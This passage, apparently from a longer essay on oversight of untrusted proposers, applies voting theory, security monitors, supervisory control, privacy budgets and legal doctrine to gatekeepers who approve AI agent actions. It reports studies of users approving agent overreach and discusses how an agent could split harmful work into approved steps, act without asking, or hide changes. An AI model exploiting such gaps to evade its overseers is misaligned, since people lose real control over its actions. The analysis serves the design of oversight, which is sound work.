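Their result depends on $\alpha$ being positive, meaning that the proposer's favorite is good for the gatekeeper on average. A gatekeeper can't assume this about an untrusted proposer. If the favorite were harmful on average, a gatekeeper that hadn't examined it should refuse it. The problem is smaller when the proposer can supply *hard information*, which the gatekeeper can verify without effort. For instance, a mathematical proof that a computer can check requires very little trust in whoever wrote it.

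### People who approve an agent's actions

A person supervising an AI agent gets many requests, has little time, and knows that the agent is usually right. Feng and colleagues describe an approver with formal authority over every consequential action, but how much real authority such approvers have is an empirical question.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent skim them, and 21 percent approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

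In the survey, 77 percent of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, since an examination is worth more when more is at stake. In addition, 74 percent said they later check the agent's changes by hand. That can restore some control, but only over actions they can still undo.

These volunteers were describing their own habits, so they are probably less careful than their answers suggest. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the finished result.

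*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides experimental evidence of what people do. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

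One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Rules set beforehand |
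|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Rules set beforehand gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically. In the private-data category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Armstrong and Vickers' gatekeeper gains by committing in advance, which most of these participants chose not to do.

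Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. The experiment began with questions about particular actions, and in 56 cases the assistant later asked to do something the participant had ruled out. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

Fatigue doesn't seem to explain much of this. People in the second group had to decide about 10 actions, yet they approved overreach slightly more often than the first group, who had to decide about all 18. The first group averaged only about eight seconds per action, but the requests were short and in plain language.

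Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defined overreach by what the assigned tasks required, and some participants may have been glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. The study didn't involve anyone's real money or messages. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. The difference between the first and third groups is fairly well supported, but the difference between the second and third was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported high levels of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of real authority.

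### When would a helpful AI ask?

Even an AI whose goals exactly match the gatekeeper's may have reason not to ask for approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for a verdict, or switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this as a game in which chance determines the value of the action and only the human knows that value.

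Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 7 on average, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

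If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, asking is worth only $7 - 10q$. Above an error rate of 30 percent, the robot does more good by acting without permission. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the theorem gives the advantage of asking as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly the human's probability of saying yes rises with the action's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers are accurate. A robot that is certain of the action's value will see no reason to ask a human who might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler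 switch it off.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. The human and the AI each see part of the situation. They still share the same goal, the human is fully rational, asking is free and there is only one decision. Garber and colleagues prove two results:

- If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human knows, it is optimal for the AI always to ask.
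- If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, it is optimal for the AI never to ask.

A weak checker supervising a capable agent may be close to the second case. The AI could also ask about every action it has found to be good, and the human could approve them all. The result would be the same, and the human would have formal authority but no real authority.

When each side knows something the other doesn't, the AI should ask in some cases but not in others. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The AI knows whether the available code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

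| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve requests only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. Having the AI run the old code without asking, and ask only about the new code, raises the average to 1.75. The human then knows any request concerns new code and can refuse it on the old system. So the best plan has the AI sometimes act without permission, even though the human is rational and the AI shares the human's goal.

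Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI should ask about everything if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but it should run one type of code without asking if the human can see the whole number. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but the human decides less often. Letting the AI send more messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one extra message changes the best plan from always asking to almost never asking.

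If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again. In the file example, the human could then approve exactly the right code on each system, for an average of 2. But this works only because they share a goal, so the human can believe the AI's reports. An untrusted proposer is more like the school board, and at a conflict of 1/4 its gatekeeper would learn nothing from its messages, however many it could send.

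## What can a gatekeeper rule out by remembering past proposals?

A gatekeeper that can't trust what the proposer tells it can still keep its own record of what it has accepted. Most of the gatekeepers described so far compare each proposal only with the current fallback, which often doesn't show how that fallback was reached. Suppose two financial analysts have the same job, but one spent last month reading an oil company's confidential plans. Whether it is safe to show an analyst a rival oil company's plans depends on what that analyst has already read.

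A *history-aware gatekeeper* bases its verdict on what it has already accepted as well as on the present proposal. It doesn't have to remember everything. We can think of it as a small machine with a state $q$ that holds whatever it needs to know about the past. In round $t$ it accepts the proposal $a_t$ if $a_t$ is in $A(q_{t-1})$, the acceptance set for its current state. It then updates the state:

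$$q_t = f(q_{t-1}, a_t).$$

After a refusal, the state stays the same. A short-sighted gatekeeper is the special case in which the state is just the current fallback.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Firewalls and operating systems contain many machines of this kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it just before a violation. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforcing this rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", because it doesn't have to record which file the program read or when. It allows everything until the program reads a file, and then blocks any message the program tries to send.

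Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation can be identified at a specific step and nothing that happens later can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. Schneider's monitor shuts down the program it watches instead of refusing a single step, but a monitor that could refuse a step and let the program continue couldn't enforce any additional rules.

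Some reasonable rules fall outside this set. For instance, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing, and there is no definite moment when a delay becomes a failure to deliver. A gatekeeper that can only accept or refuse proposals has the same weakness, since it can't make anyone propose something good.

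Remembering past proposals also doesn't always let a gatekeeper apply the whole-outcome test. A gatekeeper might want to accept the first half of a bridge, which is worthless alone, expecting the second half to follow. But the proposer may stop halfway, so a gatekeeper that must never end up worse off has to refuse the first half, however good its memory is.

A rule against leaks is even harder to enforce, because a single run of a program can't show whether the program broke it. An email that reads "meeting at three" leaks a secret only if the program would have written something else had the secret been different, and a monitor can observe only what the program actually wrote. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that also blocks many harmless emails.

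### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms often advise companies that compete with each other. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the industry's way of handling this conflict of interest into a rule for computers. The system sorts its files by company and the companies into groups of competitors. Analysts may open any file unless they have already opened one about another company in the same group.

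Suppose the system holds files on a bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst can open any of them. An analyst who starts with A's files can still open the bank's, but not B's. Likewise, an analyst who starts with B's can't open A's. The order of the requests determines which oil company's files the analyst can open, but no order gives access to both. In the committee with a voting cycle, by contrast, a proposer could get almost anything with the right order.

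A fixed list of permissions can't replace a record of past access. Brewer and Nash imagine managers who want an analyst to take over a sick colleague's files. The list shows which files the analyst is allowed to open, but the managers need to know which ones the analyst has already opened to judge whether the change is safe.

The rule has a gap when several people work together. An analyst who knows oil company A's plans might copy them into the bank's file, where another analyst who has read B's plans could see them. Both analysts would have followed the rule. Brewer and Nash close the gap by barring analysts from writing in one company's file while they can read confidential information about another. The restriction is heavy, because an analyst who advises both the bank and an oil company can write in neither file.

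Even the basic rule requires a minimum number of staff. If one group contains five competing car companies, the firm needs at least five analysts to cover them. If all five analysts have also opened oil company A's files, nobody is left who can open oil company B's. Brewer and Nash relax the rule by letting anyone read information that has had every sign of its origin removed.

### When is it enough to refuse the last bad step?

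Under the Chinese Wall, the system lets the analyst open the first oil company's files without predicting their later requests. It refuses only the request that would complete a forbidden combination.

This works much more generally. Let $B$ be the set of states that the gatekeeper wants to avoid, and suppose that:

- the starting point is not in $B$;
- the record captures all the true effects of past steps, so the gatekeeper knows which state each proposal would produce;
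- a refusal leaves things as they are.

The gatekeeper then only has to refuse proposals that lead directly into $B$. If the current state is outside $B$, a refusal keeps it there, and an acceptance leads to another state outside $B$. The same holds in every later round, whatever the proposer wants and however many steps it takes. Refusing earlier would only block harmless work, because the gatekeeper will always have another chance to refuse.

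The gatekeeper accepted parts A and B but refused C because most of the harm came from having all three. So it didn't need to guess whether the proposer had planned to add C all along.

$B$ can also include everything too far below the starting point. If the gatekeeper that tolerated a loss of 1 per step remembers that it started at 100 and refuses anything below 99, it can't lose more than 1 in total. Luce's coffee drinker could do something similar by keeping the first cup and tasting each new cup against it, instead of only against the neighboring cup.

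### Events that nobody proposes

Refusing a proposal often doesn't keep things as they are, as happened in the office with the failing phone system. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) develops a theory of this problem, called supervisory control. A supervisor in a factory can prevent some events, such as a machine starting a new job, but not others, such as a breakdown.

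Suppose an office keeps its files on a main disk and a backup. Assume that only the main disk can fail, and that staff can always restore the files if another copy exists.

| State | What can happen without a proposal | What a proposal can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Main disk and backup | Nothing harmful | Erase the backup (to 2) or copy the files to the cloud (to 5) |
| 2. Main disk only | The disk develops a fault (to 3) | Copy the files to the cloud (to 5) |
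| 3. Faulty disk only | The disk dies (to 4) | Copy the files to the cloud (to 5) |
| 4. Files lost | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. Copy in the cloud | Nothing harmful | Erase the backup (stays at 5) |

A gatekeeper that refuses only the final harmful step, deleting the last copy of the files, would let the proposer erase the backup because the originals would still exist. If the disk holding them then developed a fault and failed, the files would be lost without a further proposal for the gatekeeper to refuse. Copying them before the disk failed would save them, but the gatekeeper can't propose that.

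To be safe, the gatekeeper has to work backwards. It starts a list with state 4, the one to avoid, then adds every state that could lead to a listed state through an event nobody proposes, until there are no more to add. State 3 goes on the list because the disk may die, and then state 2 because the disk may develop a fault. Nothing leads from state 1 or 5 to a listed state without a proposal. The gatekeeper should therefore refuse a proposal to erase the backup in state 1, two events before any files would be lost, but it can allow one in state 5. If the list included the starting state, no pattern of refusals could make the files safe.

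Ramadge and Wonham state the general condition in terms of sequences of events. Let $L$ be all the sequences that are physically possible, $K$ the ones that the supervisor is willing to allow, including their beginnings, and $\Sigma_u$ the events that it can't prevent. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly the sequences in $K$ only if

$$K\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K.$$

In other words, if an event could follow an allowed sequence and the supervisor can't prevent it, the sequence with that event added must be allowed too. If $K$ fails this test, it has a single largest part that passes, though this may be empty. So there is a best way to be cautious, which blocks no more than it has to.

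A later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door but one. It must ensure that the animals never meet and that both can always return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the resulting supervisor needs only two states. While both animals are at home, either may leave, and once one has left, the supervisor shuts the other in.

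Real systems are harder because the number of combined states multiplies with each added component. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 combinations. Supervisors can also conflict. If one refuses any update before a backup and another refuses any backup before an update, the work can't start, even though either supervisor alone would let it finish.

Unlike the committee members, the gatekeeper has to foresee only what might happen in the office, not what the proposer wants, because it can refuse any later proposal. With an AI agent, however, anything the agent can do without asking is, like a disk failure, an event the gatekeeper can't prevent. The more an agent may do without approval, the earlier its gatekeeper has to start refusing proposals.

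*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) applies the same distinction to Schneider's monitors. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the logins even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because it can't stop time from passing. It could avoid violations by refusing every request, but Basin and colleagues also require that a monitor never stop a run that obeys the rule. The cautious gatekeeper in the office fails this requirement because it refuses to erase the backup even when the disk would have lasted for years.

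### Spending a budget

Sometimes no particular combination is dangerous, but every step does a little harm. The gatekeeper can then keep a running total of the harm and refuse any proposal that would take it past a limit. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of such budgets most fully for privacy.

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask statistical questions about its patients. It adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the database. *Differential privacy* measures how well this works. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, a query $M$ has a privacy cost of $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person and any set of answers $S$,

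$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With a privacy loss of 0.1, one person's presence in the database can make an answer at most about 10.5 percent more likely. A snoop who is 50 percent sure that a neighbor is in the database can't become more than 52.5 percent sure after one answer.

Under *basic composition*, the privacy losses from separate queries are summed, so 20 queries at 0.1 each add up to 2.0. The same snoop could then be as much as 88 percent sure. A gatekeeper with a limit of 2.0 has to remember only the running total, and it refuses the twenty-first query.

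The sum is usually too pessimistic, because the noise makes some answers point towards the neighbor and others away. A hospital that accepts a small probability $\delta$ of a larger loss can claim a smaller total. Kairouz and colleagues' exact formula gives these figures for the 20 queries:

| Total privacy cost | Value of $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 1.6 | about 1 in 110,000 |
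| 1.0 | about 1 in 400 |

An older and simpler formula, known as *advanced composition*, puts the total for $k$ queries at

$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, this gives 2.56 for the 20 queries, which is worse than simply adding. But for 1,000 queries it gives about 27 instead of 100, because when each query contributes little, most of the total grows with the square root of the number of queries.

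Researchers usually choose each query after seeing the last answer, as a proposer does. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that if they fix the number of queries and the privacy loss allowed for each in advance, choosing adaptively doesn't change the best bound on total loss that holds for all such queries. Adaptive choice can matter for narrower classes of queries. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) finds that it increases the total loss for one common type, though not beyond the sum of the individual losses.

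The risk is greater when researchers decide as they go how much privacy loss each query may cause and when to stop. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, prove that the plain sum is still valid in this case. The square-root formula is not valid if the hospital just applies it to the losses so far. Roughly, the formula allows for a small chance of an unlucky run of answers, and someone who sees each answer can keep querying until such a run turns up.

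Rogers and colleagues therefore define two tools. A *filter* cuts off access before the loss exceeds a budget set in advance, and an *odometer* gives a running upper limit on the loss. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, later built filters that match advanced composition even when the researcher chooses each query's privacy loss limit as the analysis proceeds. An odometer that must be right at every moment is slightly less precise. Researchers are still tightening the bounds on total loss, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) reviews recent results for queries that satisfy more than one privacy limit at once.

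A gatekeeper should be wary of assuming that the square-root savings apply to other kinds of harm. They depend on noise that the hospital adds and the researcher can't influence. A proposer that wants to do damage can choose steps whose harms don't cancel.

Adding up the harm from each proposal is a safer way to limit total harm for privacy than for most other risks. The composition theorems of differential privacy guarantee that the total privacy loss from several queries is at most the sum of their individual losses. No general theorem rules out harmful interactions in software or building projects, so the combined harm there may exceed the sum.

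### How the law links steps

When people divide one deal into several steps to get a better tax result, American courts can use the *step transaction doctrine* to treat the linked steps as a single transaction. The Tax Adviser quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. The court may ignore the stops and tax the direct route, which is close to applying the whole-outcome test after the fact.

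The difficult part is deciding which steps belong together. Under the end result test, a court asks whether the steps were really parts of a single transaction meant to reach the final result. Tax Notes describes two other tests, in which the court asks whether one step would have been pointless without the rest (the interdependence test) or whether anyone had promised to take the later steps (the binding commitment test).

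In the U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners had sold three parcels below market value and claimed deductions for the difference. The tax authority argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed because the buyer could have taken any one parcel without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. The real possibility of stopping partway counted against treating the sales as a single transaction.

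Judges also make mistakes with these tests. According to Justia's summary, *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023) concerned whether the sale of a note and a later payment of $24 million were one transaction. The lower court ruled for the government, but the appeals court set the ruling aside because the lower court had mixed the step transaction doctrine with another doctrine.

Looking at a transaction as a whole can also favor the taxpayer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989), a shareholder had exchanged a company for cash and less than 1 percent of a larger company. The government wanted to tax the cash as if it were a separate dividend. The Court treated the exchange as a whole and sided with the taxpayer.

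European environmental law deals with project splitting before construction starts. Suppose a project needs an environmental assessment only if it covers more than 50 hectares. Five neighboring 40-hectare projects would all escape assessment, although together they cover 200 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken the assessment rules by setting size thresholds for projects such as peat extraction without considering the projects' cumulative effect. The Court's reasoning depends on that combined effect, so nobody has to prove that a single developer planned to split a larger project.

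A gatekeeper is more like the environmental authority than the tax court. A tax court sees all the steps and can collect the unpaid tax even years later, but acting afterwards is little help once a bog has been drained or a database deleted.

### What the record leaves out

All of these rules depend on knowing which steps to count together. Brewer and Nash insist that the record follow the person, not the program they are using. If the system treated each program as a separate user, one analyst could use two programs to get both oil companies' files. A privacy budget likewise has to cover everyone who might pool their answers, which is hard to arrange when they seem unconnected.

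The record must also include every relevant effect. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognizes every way of doing either. The program it watches must also be unable to change the monitor's memory.

Even a complete record of past proposals doesn't by itself show which parts are dangerous together. If nobody knows that parts A, B and C are dangerous in combination, a gatekeeper that remembers accepting A and B will still accept C.

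### Checking an agent's whole record

For an AI agent, this suggests that the record should show what commands did, not just which ones the gatekeeper approved. It should include commands that needed no approval, and it should carry over between sessions if the commands' effects do. The gatekeeper should also consider what could go wrong after its next approval without another request from the agent.

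One way to remember past proposals is to have the checker read the whole record before every verdict. In a task of 200 steps, it would then read 20,100 steps in total instead of 200. Keeping a small state, such as a running total or a list of what the agent has read, takes much less computation but covers only the dangers that its designers thought of.

False alarms are often a bigger problem than the cost of reading. Suppose a checker wrongly refuses a harmless step 1 percent of the time, independently at each review. The chance that it stops a harmless task of 200 steps at least once is

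$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Keeping this figure below 5 percent would require the checker to be wrong no more than about once in 3,900 reviews. If the mistakes cluster in a few unusual tasks, the checker will interrupt far fewer tasks, but those will be very hard to finish.

An agent can recover from a single refusal if it can find another way to do the job, as Claude Code tries to do. Refusals are a bigger problem when every one goes to a person. If one task in 1,000 is harmful and the gatekeeper catches it, it will be one of about 866 tasks the gatekeeper has stopped. A person who has looked at several hundred false alarms is unlikely to study the next refusal carefully, and so may overrule the gatekeeper when it is right.

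Reviewing less often would reduce false alarms. A checker that reads the record every 20 steps makes ten reviews in a task of 200 steps, and with the same error rate it would stop about 10 percent of harmless tasks. But the agent could then take up to 19 steps after completing a dangerous combination before the next review. Running a check that uses little compute at every step, to look for combinations that designers already know about, would reduce that risk. The checker could also read the full record before any action that can't be undone.

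## Which rules of procedure limit the proposer, and what do they cost?

A gatekeeper can keep a record by itself. Rules of procedure go further, because they change what the proposer may do or when a decision becomes final. The four-option committee is a good test of such rules. With three proposals, the proposer can lead it from z to w whether its members are short-sighted or far-sighted, although all of them prefer z. (Member 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y, member 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and member 3 ranks them y, z, w, x.)

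### A final vote against the starting point

The whole-outcome test becomes a rule of procedure if the committee must end by comparing its result with z and keep z unless a majority prefers the result.

| Result before the final vote | Prefer it to z | Prefer z | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 and 3 | 1 | y |
| x | 2 | 1 and 3 | z |
| w | Nobody | 1, 2 and 3 | z |

Only y beats z. The proposer likes z least, so it offers y and then stops. Far-sighted members also end at y, since everyone knows that choosing x or w would lead back to z. But y is member 1's least favorite option, so the final vote protects the majority but not every member.

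The final vote makes the order of the earlier steps much less useful to the proposer, because the whole series amounts to one offer against z. The proposer still chooses what to offer and what to withhold, so it can do as well as in the setter model. A gatekeeper with an ideal of 50 and a fallback of 20 could still end up at 80.

A final vote can also help a single gatekeeper that judges individual steps badly. The gatekeeper that slid from 100 to 50 in steps too small to refuse would notice the difference at the end, and the one that passed parts A, B and C separately would see 20 units of harm. But this only works if the gatekeeper can judge the whole, and several hundred changes at once can be harder to judge than any one of them.

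The rule does not fully limit a proposer who can bring several bills. Ali and colleagues note that their analysis still applies when a legislature gives each bill a final vote but can pass more than one before the policy takes effect. The first bill replaces z with y. The second bill's final vote then compares x with y, and the third bill's compares w with x. All three pass, and the committee again ends up with w. To prevent this, every final vote has to compare the result with z, even after earlier bills have passed.

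A user who reviews each of an AI agent's sessions as a whole, but compares it only with the end of the previous session, could likewise miss changes that build up over several sessions.

### Holding actions back

A final vote also requires that nothing take effect before it. A legislature can amend a bill forty times and then reject it, and the old law stays in force throughout. But if an agent has already emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a file, a refusal at the end can't undo that.

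Without this condition, applying the test can even do harm. Suppose an agent's first action lowers the value of a system from 10 to 6 and can't be undone, and its next action would raise the value to 8. The result fails the test because 8 is less than 10, but refusing the second action would leave the system at 6.

There are two ways to meet the condition. The agent can work on a copy, such as a duplicate of a program's code, which replaces the original only if the gatekeeper approves the result. Or the system can hold actions back, for example by keeping emails in an outbox and payments in a queue until the final review.

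Both ways lose time and information. While the agent works on its copy, other people may change the original, so the approved version may no longer fit. A held email gets no reply, so an agent that needs the customer's answer before it can continue has to stop. The practical compromise is to review the work just before each action that can't be undone, comparing everything done so far with the original starting point. A task with one such action needs two reviews, one before the action and one at the end. If most of a task's actions can't be undone, it needs so many reviews that the process barely resembles a single final vote.

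### Giving one member a veto

Now drop the final vote and give one member a veto, so that a proposal needs a majority that includes that member.

| Veto holder | What happens from z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | z is member 1's favorite, so nothing passes | z |
| Member 2 | y passes with members 2 and 3, then x with members 1 and 2; member 2 refuses w | x |
| Member 3 | y passes with members 2 and 3; member 3 refuses everything after that | y |

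No veto holder ends up worse off than it started. A short-sighted veto holder refuses every step that would make things worse for it, so the no-loss result applies. The same is true of a veto holder with foresight. Ali and colleagues prove that their formula for the final outcome holds under any voting rule, once the favorite-improvement step counts only proposals that can pass under that rule. With a veto, each step has to be an improvement for the veto holder, so the final outcome can't be worse for it than the starting point. In this example each veto holder even gets its favorite option, but the veto doesn't guarantee that.

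The other members have no such guarantee. If member 2 has the veto, the committee ends at x, although members 1 and 3 both prefer z. The same happens with money. Suppose three short-sighted members have $3 each, member 1 has a veto, and members vote yes when a proposal doesn't affect them. The proposer first takes member 3's money with the votes of members 1 and 2, then takes member 2's with the votes of members 1 and 3. The proposer ends up with $6, and only member 1 still has $3.

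Giving everyone a veto would protect everyone, but it would also block many improvements. If the committee started at x, member 2 could block both z and w, even though members 1 and 3 prefer either one to x. For a panel of automated checkers, vetoes also increase false alarms. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly refuses a harmless action 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. If any checker can block an action, the panel stops about 3 percent of harmless actions. If blocking requires two refusals, the panel stops about 0.03 percent.

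With a veto in place, the proposer can still choose what to offer and in what order, but can't use these choices against the veto holder.

### Letting someone else propose

The right to amend lets the gatekeeper choose options the proposer never offers. A gatekeeper with an ideal of 50 that receives a proposal of 80 can change it to 50 and keep the whole gain. The drawback, as with the school board's study, is that a proposer who expects others to rewrite its work has less reason to become an expert.

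A counter-proposal is less simple in a committee with a voting cycle. Suppose that after the proposer's three rounds, one member may make a last proposal. If the committee has reached w, any member could improve on it, since both z and y would pass. But the proposer can anticipate this and stop at a different outcome.

| Who makes the last proposal | Outcome if voters are short-sighted | Outcome if voters are far-sighted |
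|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | x | z |
| Member 2 | x | x |
| Member 3 | y | y |

The proposer never gets w. But the right to make the last proposal can leave member 1 worse off. If the voters are short-sighted, the proposer gets y accepted and then stops. Since y is member 1's least favorite option and only x can beat it, member 1 proposes x. Without the right to propose, member 1 would have ended up with w, which it prefers to x. If the members are far-sighted, members 1 and 3 see that y leads to x, so they refuse y and avoid this outcome.

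Rival proposers weaken the original proposer further, since it can no longer keep an option off the agenda. When the options lie along a line, competition should bring the outcome to the median member's ideal. In the four-option example, competition alone can't settle the outcome, because every option loses to at least one other. The outcome then depends on who proposes last, which can give that proposer great power.

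A second AI agent could prepare an alternative plan. This roughly doubles the work, and it helps only if the two agents have different faults and aims. A copy of the first agent would probably have the same ones. A checker could also write its own counter-proposals, but a weak checker may write bad ones. The checker would also become a proposer, so someone else would have to check what it wrote.

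### One subject at a time

A rule can also limit what goes into each proposal. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures avoid the disorder of majority cycles partly by dividing their work among committees, giving each committee a limited jurisdiction, and restricting how the parent body can amend a committee's proposals. Members' preferences and the rules can then together make an outcome stable, even if some majority would prefer another. Shepsle called such an outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium*.

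Suppose the council that votes on roads and parks lets each proposal change only one of the two budgets. Ruth's ideal is (0, 0), Sam's is (10, 0) and Tess's is (0, 10). At (0, 0), no proposal can pass, because Ruth and Tess want no change to the road budget, and Ruth and Sam want none to the park budget. Sam and Tess would both prefer (4, 4), but nobody may propose it because it changes both budgets.

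The rule makes (0, 0) stable but does not lead the council there. Suppose policy starts at (3, 3), members are short-sighted, and the proposer wants (−8, −6). Without the rule, the proposer could get exactly that. The rule turns each budget into a separate setter model with a median ideal of 0.

| Policy | In favor | Distance from Ruth | From Sam | From Tess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | The start | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
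| (−3, 3) | Ruth and Tess | 4.2 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| (−3, −3) | Ruth and Sam | 4.2 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Under the rule, the proposer can go no further than (−3, −3), since a majority would refuse any larger cut to either budget. The result still fails the whole-outcome test, because Sam and Tess would both vote to return to (3, 3), but no single proposal may change both budgets.

The rule itself may also not last, because Sam and Tess prefer (4, 4) to (0, 0) and so have a reason to suspend the rule that blocks it. The political scientist William Riker raised a similar concern in 1980. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) discusses an answer that treats rules as part of a wider equilibrium of people's behavior instead of as fixed from outside. A legislature can change its own procedure, but an agent's gatekeeper doesn't have to accept proposals to change its rules. If it does accept them, the protection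 is much weaker.

### Single-subject rules in American states

Some version of this rule is in the constitutions of 43 of the 50 American states, according to CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024). *The Single-Subject Rule* gives Ohio's as a typical example. It limits each bill to one subject and requires the bill's title to state that subject clearly.

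The rule is usually meant to prevent *logrolling*, in which legislators combine measures that would fail separately, and *riders*, unpopular measures attached to a popular bill. It would have helped the three voters in the policy-slicing example, because the proposer got its policies through only by putting halves of different policies in the same bill.

But suppose each voter gains 3 from one policy, as in that example, and loses only 1 from each of the other two. A single bill with all three leaves every voter 1 better off. Proposed one at a time, all three still fail two to one, so the rule that stopped the bad deal also blocks this good one. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* argues that logrolling isn't necessarily harmful, that riders are the greater threat, and that putting a compromise in one act makes politics more transparent than spreading it over several.

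To apply the single-subject rule, a judge has to decide what counts as one subject, and nobody has found a reliable way to do this. In 2023, opponents of a Nebraska law that covered both abortion and gender-affirming care claimed that it broke the rule. Its supporters could presumably describe both parts as health care. The Brennan Center's *How Much Is Too Much in a Bill or Amendment?* finds that state courts still haven't settled how to distinguish logrolling from ordinary compromise. Enforcement varies widely, and the political scientist David Schultz told CSG Midwest that Minnesota's rule has been "de facto dead" for a quarter century.

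Strict enforcement of the single-subject rule can also strengthen the main proposer by weakening its rivals. In 24 states, citizens can bypass the legislature and put their own laws to a statewide vote. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, reports that courts have begun to enforce the rule strictly against these initiatives, striking down those they consider too broad.

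The equivalent rule for an agent would limit each request to one kind of change. This stops the agent from hiding an unwanted change among useful ones, but the agent still chooses the order of its requests and what it never proposes. The rule also makes harmful interactions between separately approved parts harder to see. Somebody must also define a "kind of change", which may be no easier than defining a subject.

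### An order set by someone else

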